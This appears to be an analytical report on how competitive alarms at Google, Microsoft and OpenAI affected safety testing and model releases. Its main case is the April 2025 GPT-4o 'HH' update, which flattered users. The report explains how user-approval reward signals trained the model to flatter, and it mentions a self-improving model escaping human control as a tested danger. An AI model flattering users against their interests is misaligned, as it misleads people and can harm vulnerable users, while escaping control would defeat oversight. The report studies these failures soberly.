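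His first point received less attention but may matter more for safety. Brin told the researchers that code matters most because AGI will arrive through "takeoff", when AI improves itself, probably with a lot of human help at first. He presented takeoff as the way to win and mentioned no risk. In April 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) explained that OpenAI's framework for testing dangerous capabilities treats the same prospect, a model that starts to improve itself and escapes human control, as one of the critical dangers to check for.

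### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, 27 days after Brin's note, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card with the release.

Google had promised such reports three times. At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish one for every major public release that advanced the state of the art, including the results of adversarial testing. It accepted a similar G7 code that October and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the report was missing because the release was "experimental",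 and that Google would publish one when it launched the finished version. Yet TIME later reported that, a few days before Doshi's statement, Google had given the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations on 28 April. The company had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but none that were dangerous yet. A longer report followed in late June.

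On X, Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two possible explanations for the thin model card, both reported by Kahn and Nolan. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. Google's statements fit the second explanation better, but they come from the company under criticism, and TIME reported that the model had already reached all free users.

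On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI, 2025) now has 63 signatories. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests. The first demand would have prevented Google from defending itself by calling a publicly available model "experimental".

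Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. But Google also told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. The institute's tests therefore could not have informed the decision to release the model, though they could still have found problems for Google to fix.

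Whether Google broke a promise is less clear than the letter implies. The passage Google's critics quoted from the Seoul commitments requires companies to report publicly but sets no deadline, and Google did eventually report. The delay still deserved criticism, even if it broke no pledge, because outsiders had to judge the model without a model card for three weeks.

The only known link between Brin's note and the late card is that the card came after the note. No source has said that the note changed the release date, the tests or the timing of the card, and nobody has shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer filters than earlier models. Competition across the industry explains the late card at least as well as the note does. In the same season, OpenAI, where Brin has no influence, published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and critics said Meta's card for Llama 4 was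 similarly thin. Complaints about haste at Google also predated the note. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* cited reporting by Wired that several product reviewers had quit because they felt the company had not fully addressed their concerns, and that Google's trust and safety teams had later added staff.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Willison (2025) linked to the model card on the day Google released the model in November 2025.

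### Rank fear, or just a technical audience?

At Microsoft, the answers to the five questions about motive suggest fear of falling behind in 2019 and something closer to ambition in 2022. Scott wrote his email because of Google's lead. The pressure Montgomery described began more cheerfully, when Nadella first saw OpenAI's newest model that summer. Schillace worried about arriving second. Ethics work gave way to the push, which suggests that leaders valued speed more. Whether they gave up near-term income is weak evidence of motive here, because Bing had far less search advertising to lose than Google did.

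Brin did not name a rival or launch that prompted his note. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that week, but AI companies release models so often that the timing proves little. He wanted to win a race and described losing it as the threat. He did not postpone anything or give up any income.

None of the three writers is known to have set a revenue target. How much that matters depends on who was reading. Scott was writing to Nadella, the chief executive, who would have to fund whatever he proposed and who forwarded the email to the finance chief. Both readers would have welcomed a financial argument, so the lack of one in the legible text is some evidence that Scott cared most about the technical gap, though the redacted passages could show otherwise. Schillace's readers are unknown, and his phrase "long-term winner" could refer to standing or to profit.

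Brin was writing to researchers who do not set prices or sell anything, so he would probably have left revenue out whatever he feared. Google's engineers do sometimes hear about money, as they did in the 2019 code yellow, but the head of Search objected then, which gives a leader reason to avoid the subject. The argument that Brin feared losing rank therefore has to rest on his remarks about the race, and those are clear enough.

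Separate evidence shows that both companies wanted the income. Platformer noted that when Microsoft relaunched Bing, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Cai reported that Google had long pushed for DeepMind's AI to power more of its software and make more money. But Microsoft was telling investors what it hoped to gain, and Cai was describing the hopes of Google as a whole, so neither report shows that Schillace or Brin feared losing revenue. Brin's complaint about filters comes closest to a commercial worry, since people who keep getting refusals may switch to another company's chatbot, but he did not make that argument.

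## OpenAI's alarms before December 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. The launch had a firm date, but reporters have found no code red or other declared alarm behind it. The declared alarms came later, and included two code oranges in 2025 about how ChatGPT behaved towards its users. These two pushed the company in nearly opposite directions.

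### A launch date instead of a code

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o. The Post cited three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests were part of OpenAI's new "preparedness" protocol for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the deaths of many people. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to use the protocol. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers compressed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

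A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. He had expected the problem and agreed on a fallback in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which receives the results and advises the leaders, that there would be little time to study them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said the company had held back some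 multimedia features to continue safety work on them and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan is the strongest part of this defence, because a bad test result would not have forced the leaders to choose between the launch date and the safety team. But the plan also shows that OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o in May, whatever the tests found.

How much the rush mattered is unclear. The employees who complained expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report any danger that the testers had missed. There was also no earlier review of the same kind to compare with the one-week review. Two former employees described a wider problem. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, before the launch, spoke of a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks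 of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both had left unhappy, but the preparedness team's representative also said that his colleagues had agreed not to conduct a review that way again.

The Post did not say why the date was chosen, so the episode offers little evidence about whether the leaders were worried about revenue or about their position among competitors. It does show that an ordinary deadline can cut the time for a safety review, even when executives have not issued an urgent order.

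### Code reds over DeepSeek and Claude

Before December 2025, OpenAI declared code reds in response to threats "ranging from China's DeepSeek to Anthropic's Claude", according to Kahn and colleagues. That range may include threats they did not name.

Altman told the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025 that OpenAI had gone into code red over DeepSeek near the start of that year, as Okemwa reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 model on 20 January. A week later its chatbot overtook ChatGPT in downloads, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's house of cards seems primed to collapse*. Altman said that DeepSeek had exposed some weaknesses in OpenAI's product strategy, and that code reds had historically lasted six or eight weeks. If this one started within days of DeepSeek's success, it probably ended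 by late March.

Far less is known about the code red over Claude, the chatbot from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Kahn and colleagues gave no date and did not say which version of Claude caused it. In *Not the first time OpenAI declared ‘Code Red’, top executive reveals*, Bloomberg's Rachel Metz did not report which threats had prompted the earlier code reds that Chen mentioned.

The limited evidence suggests that OpenAI feared losing its rank among competitors. A person recently briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman sees a new competitor as a kind of pandemic, to be fought before it spreads. "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," Altman has said. DeepSeek's model was cheap to develop, so it could also have forced OpenAI to lower its prices, but Altman did not mention prices in the remarks that Okemwa reported.

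None of these reports covers testing or review during either code red. Staff may have kept to their usual checks, or those who saw the checks get worse may not have told a reporter.

### How users' choices shaped GPT-4o

In early 2023 Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, had OpenAI hire an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. He said some colleagues asked why it would matter. By April 2025 the share of people who came back every day or every week had become an important measure for the company. Turley described the change to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that the Khaleej Times reprinted. It was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some conducted with the company's approval.

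OpenAI measured what users liked and also trained its models on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the procedure. Engineers start with a model that has already learned to predict text, and train it on ideal answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, *reward signals* rate them, and the engineers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

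An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.4 from a user-approval signal, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. The model would then learn to flatter, even though nobody had told it to and the main signal still scored the frank answer higher.

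Data of this kind, known as *user signals*, played a large part in making GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI trained the model on millions of users' choices between two answers shown side by side, using a method called LUPO internally. GPT-4o then scored highly on LM Arena, a public leaderboard ranking models by users' votes between paired answers. Some staff warned about the approach. The LM Arena scores were less reassuring than they looked, because voters there make the same sort of choice that the training had rewarded. A model trained to appeal to people in a quick comparison would score well whether or not its advice was good.

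User feedback is still useful because, as OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But people rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so their ratings can reward pleasant praise and miss the damage from bad advice, which may take weeks to appear.

Some people at OpenAI had worried about emotional attachment long before GPT-4o. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends. She asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it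 was foreseen". In 2023 the Bing chatbot's outbursts prompted another internal discussion, this time about how models might manipulate people.

OpenAI first studied ChatGPT's effect on its users' emotions in the autumn of 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The new, more human-sounding voice made no difference, though they had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them worse off, or people who were already lonely may have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, OpenAI had reason to be careful about treating more use as a sign of success.

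### The update of April 2025

Turley oversaw an update to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. Engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

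The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried out HH in what the company called a "vibe check", as it did with each new version. A member of the team said colleagues had found HH "off". It was too inclined to prolong conversations, and it praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, the chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree at the expense of accuracy.

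OpenAI released HH anyway, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday 25 April, when Altman announced on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Complaints came at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began withdrawing HH, which took about 24 hours.

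OpenAI described the objection more mildly than its employees did. It wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some of them were more concerned about tone and style or felt that the model was "slightly" off. Three employees, however, described a Slack channel about sycophancy itself. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but never recorded it in a formal test result. The difference matters because releasing a model despite vague unease is easier to excuse than releasing it despite a fault that colleagues had already named. On either account, OpenAI knew that its experienced testers had doubts but gave more weight to users' approval. The company later called this "the wrong call" without naming the person who made it.

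The Model Behavior team seems to have had no power to stop the launch. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered harm done by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. It also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those tests mainly to track general progress. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, even though its published rules for the model discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. HH could therefore pass its safety review while the people best placed to notice the fault were telling colleagues that something was wrong.

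OpenAI explained the cause twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the company published within days of the rollback, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. An outside critique, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called this explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's longer account of 2 May was much better. In it, the company said the update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and to how fresh its data was. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This explanation was preliminary, but it agrees with what employees told the Times and explains why testing each change separately had not been enough.

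No report links the HH update to a code red, and the one over DeepSeek had probably ended about a month earlier. Good metrics outweighed a team's doubts about HH, which is the failure people fear from urgent orders, but this happened in what was by OpenAI's standards an ordinary product cycle. Because OpenAI treats users' return visits as a measure of success, it can favour the version that brings them back even without an emergency.

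### What OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG. The company told the public that this version was more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

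The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in August. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, weeks before HH came out. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

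These cases do not prove that flattery caused the crises, and nobody knows how many of the same people would have become ill anyway. HH was available for less than a week, so it can't explain crises that continued all spring and summer. If sycophantic training contributed, versions that stayed in use for months, including GG, probably mattered more than HH, the version that made the news.

OpenAI was poorly placed to notice signs of distress or self-harm in users' conversations because its investigators were not yet looking for them. They were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. One of the first warnings came in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

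### The first code orange, and what improved

OpenAI declared a code orange in the spring of 2025 and put resources into the sycophancy problem, the Journal reported. Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not mention the code orange, but they described what may have been part of the same effort. On Monday 28 April, the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. Turley remembered thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." The company decided to speed up work on tests for sycophancy.

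This urgent directive was at least meant to serve safety. OpenAI also had a self-interested reason to act, because its most vocal users hated HH and a chatbot that people mock hurts a company's reputation. But withdrawing HH alone would have been the fastest way to end the embarrassment, and OpenAI did more than that.

OpenAI promised several changes to its reviews. The most important was that a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch. The company committed to stopping a release on testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", the situation it had misjudged in April. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. The value of these promises depends on what OpenAI does the next time a popular version worries the testers.

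The changes to the product are easier to assess. In August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. Its main fault was that it could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked on the earlier study also found a marked improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both groups were outside OpenAI, which makes their findings more persuasive than the company's own, although one had been its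 research partner. The weaknesses they found matter because long conversations and dependence were both prominent in the cases that the Times had collected.

An update in October made GPT-5 better at recognising people in distress and calming the conversation. OpenAI estimated that the update led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of its own standards in sensitive mental health conversations. This is a relative figure, so the failure rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

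OpenAI also introduced safeguards separate from the model's answers. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI started searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, and set up alerts for parents if their child spoke of plans to harm themselves. It also planned to verify users' ages and give teenagers a more restrictive model.

After GPT-5's release, a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations to estimate how many users were at risk. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

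Both numbers count people who showed signs while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause, so they are not estimates of how many people it harmed. They also can't be used to judge whether GPT-5 helped, because OpenAI had not been looking for such signs in the spring and had no earlier figure for comparison. Altman had described the people at risk as a very small percentage of users "in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Most people in that group will not show signs of psychosis in any given week, so their estimate doesn't contradict OpenAI's. But the number of people a flattering chatbot could affect may be far larger than the number already showing signs.

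### The second code orange

Some users disliked GPT-5 because they found it cold, and a few felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "quirky". It also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, and said it would ask a new council of outside experts how these might affect people's well-being.

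The same month, Turley announced a code orange to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He also said that the new version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries called the chatbot version "new, safer" when summarizing his complaint, but they did not put those words in quotation marks, so Turley may not have called it safer or complained about its safety. But he did complain, within months of its release, about the model that OpenAI had made less flattering.

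OpenAI raised the October alarm because ChatGPT was not pleasing users enough, whereas the spring alarm had been about it pleasing them too much. These concerns do not strictly conflict, since a chatbot can be quicker, warmer and more useful without flattering people, and there is no evidence that Turley asked anyone to remove a safeguard. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that OpenAI aimed to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it treated people's return to ChatGPT as a sign that it was useful, which is surely true for many users.

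Yet the new goal favored versions like HH, which had stood out in the April A/B tests partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. The main ways to raise the number of daily active users are to get occasional users to return daily and to attract new people. The goal did not require longer conversations, where the known safeguards were weakest, since someone who asks one question a day counts as much as someone who talks for six hours. But a team choosing between two versions, with a target to meet by December, has a reason to prefer the one that brings more people back each day. OpenAI's promise in May to let testers' doubts outweigh good usage figures could prevent that choice.

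Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day, so the target of a 5% increase meant adding at least ten million daily users in three months or less.

Turley's stated reason was competition, which is direct evidence of rank fear. The evidence for revenue fear is weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors and that more users would help it justify its valuation, but this was their own analysis, and none of the phrases they quoted from Turley concerned money. The rest of the memo might change this assessment, since the 5% goal was one of several and the others are not public. It is also unclear what, if anything, staff had to put aside.

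It is unknown whether OpenAI reached Turley's 5% goal. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), the Journal reported in April 2026 that the company had missed internal targets for both revenue and users some months earlier, but Axios did not connect the missed targets with Turley's goal. By early December, Altman had raised the code orange for ChatGPT to a code red.

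## OpenAI's code red of December 2025

On Monday 1 December 2025, one day after ChatGPT's third anniversary, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red for the chatbot. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story that day and quoted from the memo, which The Wall Street Journal also saw. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) relied on people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT*. Its chief operating officer discussed the code red on stage eight days later.

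### What Altman ordered

"We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, in a line Goldman quoted from The Information. According to the Journal, he asked for improvements in personalisation (tailoring replies using stored facts about a user and some of their earlier conversations), speed and reliability, and the range of questions the chatbot could answer. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) summarised The Information's list, which also included image generation, where Google had attracted users with a tool called Nano Banana. Bloomberg reported that Altman had not said exactly which fixes should come first. These accounts are compatible if he named broad areas and let the teams choose the fixes.

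The people responsible for improving ChatGPT would hold a daily call, and Altman encouraged temporary transfers from other teams. To make room, he delayed work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) for shopping and health. He did not plan to scrap these projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025).

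About a week later, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Jacobs did not mention Sora when summarising the newspaper's first story, so the first published list of postponed projects was probably incomplete, and others may still be unreported.

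Altman also told staff that OpenAI was still performing well on many fronts, and that GPT-5.2, due the following week, beat Google's new Gemini 3 in internal tests.

### The earlier note about "rough vibes"

Altman had already written to staff about Google that autumn, and several reports have confused that note with the code red. In the earlier note, he warned that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and said he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". OpenAI's researchers had heard that Google had a new AI that seemed to have surpassed theirs in how it was developed. Altman wrote that "we are catching up fast" and that most people would still think of ChatGPT as AI itself.

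Sources disagree about when Altman wrote of rough vibes and economic headwinds. *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google* (Palazzolo, 2025) published these quotations in The Information on 20 November and dated the note to "last month", meaning October. Google released Gemini 3 the week the article appeared, so Altman was anticipating the launch when he wrote. Goldman, writing on 2 December, dated the note to the previous week. The Daily Upside, writing in December, dated it to "last month", meaning November. Kahn and colleagues attributed the remarks to the code red memo itself.

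The mix-up matters because "economic headwinds" is the only phrase quoted from either document that concerns money. If Altman had written it in the code red memo, it would be direct evidence that fear of losing revenue helped prompt the order. Since he wrote it at least a month earlier, it shows only that he already expected Google's progress to cost OpenAI money for a while.

### How much ground OpenAI had lost

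Gemini 3 came out about two weeks before the memo and gave OpenAI good reason to worry about its rank. It set a record on MathArena Apex, a test of especially hard questions from recent mathematics contests, and beat competing models on several programming tests. It also passed OpenAI's models on the LM Arena leaderboard by a wide margin, according to the Journal story reprinted at length in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). A week after Gemini 3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported that it did better still on several tests of coding and computer use.

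OpenAI may have had a deeper technical problem with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kahn and colleagues mentioned rumours that many of its large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than earlier ones. Google credited pre-training with part of Gemini 3's improvement. Altman gave the rumours some support in August 2026, when he told TIME that on pre-training "we fell behind where we wanted to be" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, 2026).

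The user figures were less alarming than the test results. Google's count of monthly Gemini app users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, an increase of 44%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The gap would have been wider on a common measure, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, and a weekly count misses most of them.

Web traffic is a common measure of use, though it leaves out people who use the apps. Kahn and colleagues cited preliminary figures from SimilarWeb, a firm that estimates website visits. Gemini's site had 1.351 billion visits in November, up 14.3% on October. ChatGPT's had 5.844 billion, down from about 6 billion, its second monthly fall of the year. But November is a day shorter than October, and ChatGPT's daily average was flat, at roughly 194 million visits in October and 195 million in November. Flat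 traffic was still a problem for a company used to rapid growth, particularly while its competitor was growing quickly. ChatGPT still had more than four times as many visits as Gemini.

OpenAI's position looked worst among business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of that market had fallen to 27%, against 40% for Anthropic and 21% for Google. OpenAI objected that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and said that more than a million business customers used OpenAI's tools and that their usage had risen sharply over the year. Menlo's investment is a fair reason to distrust the exact percentages. But OpenAI's numbers do not contradict them, because a company can gain customers and still lose share if its competitors grow faster. Palazzolo also noted separate reporting by The Information that Anthropic was on course to earn more than OpenAI in 2025 from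 selling developers and businesses direct access to its models.

The only target quoted from the memo is a top ranking. In an instruction about using data on people's preferences, Altman wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Keegan's *Altman: Gemini 3 had less of an impact than we had feared* reports that he told the television channel CNBC on 11 December that Gemini 3 had "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared". He was appearing with Disney's chief executive to discuss Disney's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, so he had reason to sound confident. Still, the remark suggests that OpenAI's leaders had expected Gemini to take users or usage from ChatGPT and that the loss had so far been smaller than expected.

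### The money OpenAI needed

OpenAI made no profit and depended on raising money often. In the summer and autumn of 2025, Altman had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centres, chips and other infrastructure, more than a hundred times the $13 billion of revenue the company expected that year. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, that OpenAI would spend the money over a very long period. According to Jacobs, the company's projections implied that it needed about $200 billion of annual revenue by 2030 to become profitable.

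To grow from $13 billion to $200 billion in five years, OpenAI's revenue would have to rise by about 73% a year. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* put its 2025 revenue at $20 billion, which would lower the required growth to about 58% a year. Both rates are slower than OpenAI's recent growth, as its revenue had roughly tripled each year since 2023. But few companies keep growing this fast once they are large, and OpenAI could hardly do it if people were leaving its main product.

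OpenAI also had to persuade investors to cover its losses. It expected to spend over $100 billion more than it took in over the coming years, and would probably need to raise about as much. Google, by contrast, had generated over $70 billion of spare cash in the previous four quarters. Investors had put more than $60 billion into OpenAI, most recently at a valuation of $500 billion, and Palazzolo wrote that they did so because they believed it would keep dominating its market. Losing its lead could therefore hurt OpenAI's finances well before many customers cancelled their subscriptions.

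Stock markets were already reacting. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in a group of companies connected to OpenAI had risen 74% that year, while a similar group tied to Google's parent, Alphabet, had risen 146%. Doubts about OpenAI had begun with the mixed reception of GPT-5 in August and grown after Gemini 3's good reviews. The full story by Schechner and colleagues, reprinted by Low, warned that OpenAI could struggle to stay in business if it kept falling behind.

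That warning was the reporters' analysis, as was most of the financial reasoning published about the code red. The sums gave OpenAI good reason to worry about money, but it had signed the contracts months before the memo. The memo came just after the release of Gemini 3, and no missed forecast or failed funding round is known to have come so soon before it.

### Why advertising had to wait

Altman's most revealing decision was to postpone advertising even though OpenAI needed the income. Kahn and colleagues listed advertising and expanded online shopping among the "major revenue generators" that the company was counting on to break even by 2030, so Altman was not acting mainly out of fear for that winter's revenue.

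Altman may have made the decision to regain OpenAI's lead, even if it meant less income, which would make it a case of rank fear. Or he may have been protecting future income, since OpenAI would have little to sell advertisers if its users were leaving for Gemini.

Delaying ads was a fairly small sacrifice in either case, because OpenAI was not yet selling any on ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT, delays ads* reports that the company had not publicly acknowledged working on ads, though The Information's source said it was testing several types, including ads related to online shopping. OpenAI had announced no launch date, so it is unknown how many weeks of ad income Altman gave up.

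On 16 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the memo, OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that the company would soon begin testing the delayed ads. The tests started on 9 February for logged-in adults in the United States on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. The ads appeared below the chatbot's answers and were labelled as sponsored. OpenAI did not show them near topics such as health and politics, or to users it believed were under 18.

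Simo's announcement listed principles, including that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see users' conversations, and that OpenAI would "prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue". This is close to the second reading of the December decision, in which the company puts users first and earns money from them later. But Simo was introducing something many users would dislike, so she had every reason to describe OpenAI's priorities this way.

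OpenAI was also open about needing the money. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that ads would help pay for the infrastructure behind the free and cheap versions. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in Davos that the company had to "create a strong business model" to bring AI to people who cannot pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the plan to a possible public share sale. Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024. According to Storyboard18, he now cited the immense cost of running AI systems and the many users who preferred not to pay.

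The timing helps to separate the two readings, because the code red was still in force when the ad tests began. If Altman had put rank ahead of income altogether, he would probably have kept advertising on hold until the code red ended. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*, citing CNBC, reports that Altman told staff on 6 February, three days before the tests, that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. The sequence fits a company that wanted to secure its audience before showing it ads. However, Simo had announced the tests three weeks before Altman's message, so the recovery may not have been the reason for them.

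Personalisation, one of the memo's goals, turned out to be useful to advertisers too. During its ad tests, OpenAI matched ads to the subject of a conversation and, unless the user turned this off, to past chats. A chatbot that knows its users better can give them more relevant answers and show them more relevant ads. Nothing in the reported parts of the memo suggests that Altman had ads in mind when he asked for more personalisation, and users could want it for its own sake.

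The evidence that Altman feared falling behind competitors is more direct than the evidence that he feared losing revenue. A competitor's launch came just before the order, he aimed for the top of a leaderboard, and he delayed projects that would have brought in money. The evidence for the fear about revenue is his October note, in which he expected Google's progress to hurt OpenAI economically. That longer-term fear probably explains why rank mattered so much to him, but not why he raised the alarm that particular week.

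OpenAI later expanded the ads. In March it reported that they had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It also announced tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May it announced plans for five more countries, including Britain and Japan. Simo told Heath (2026) that she expected ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue for "probably forever".

### A tool for focus

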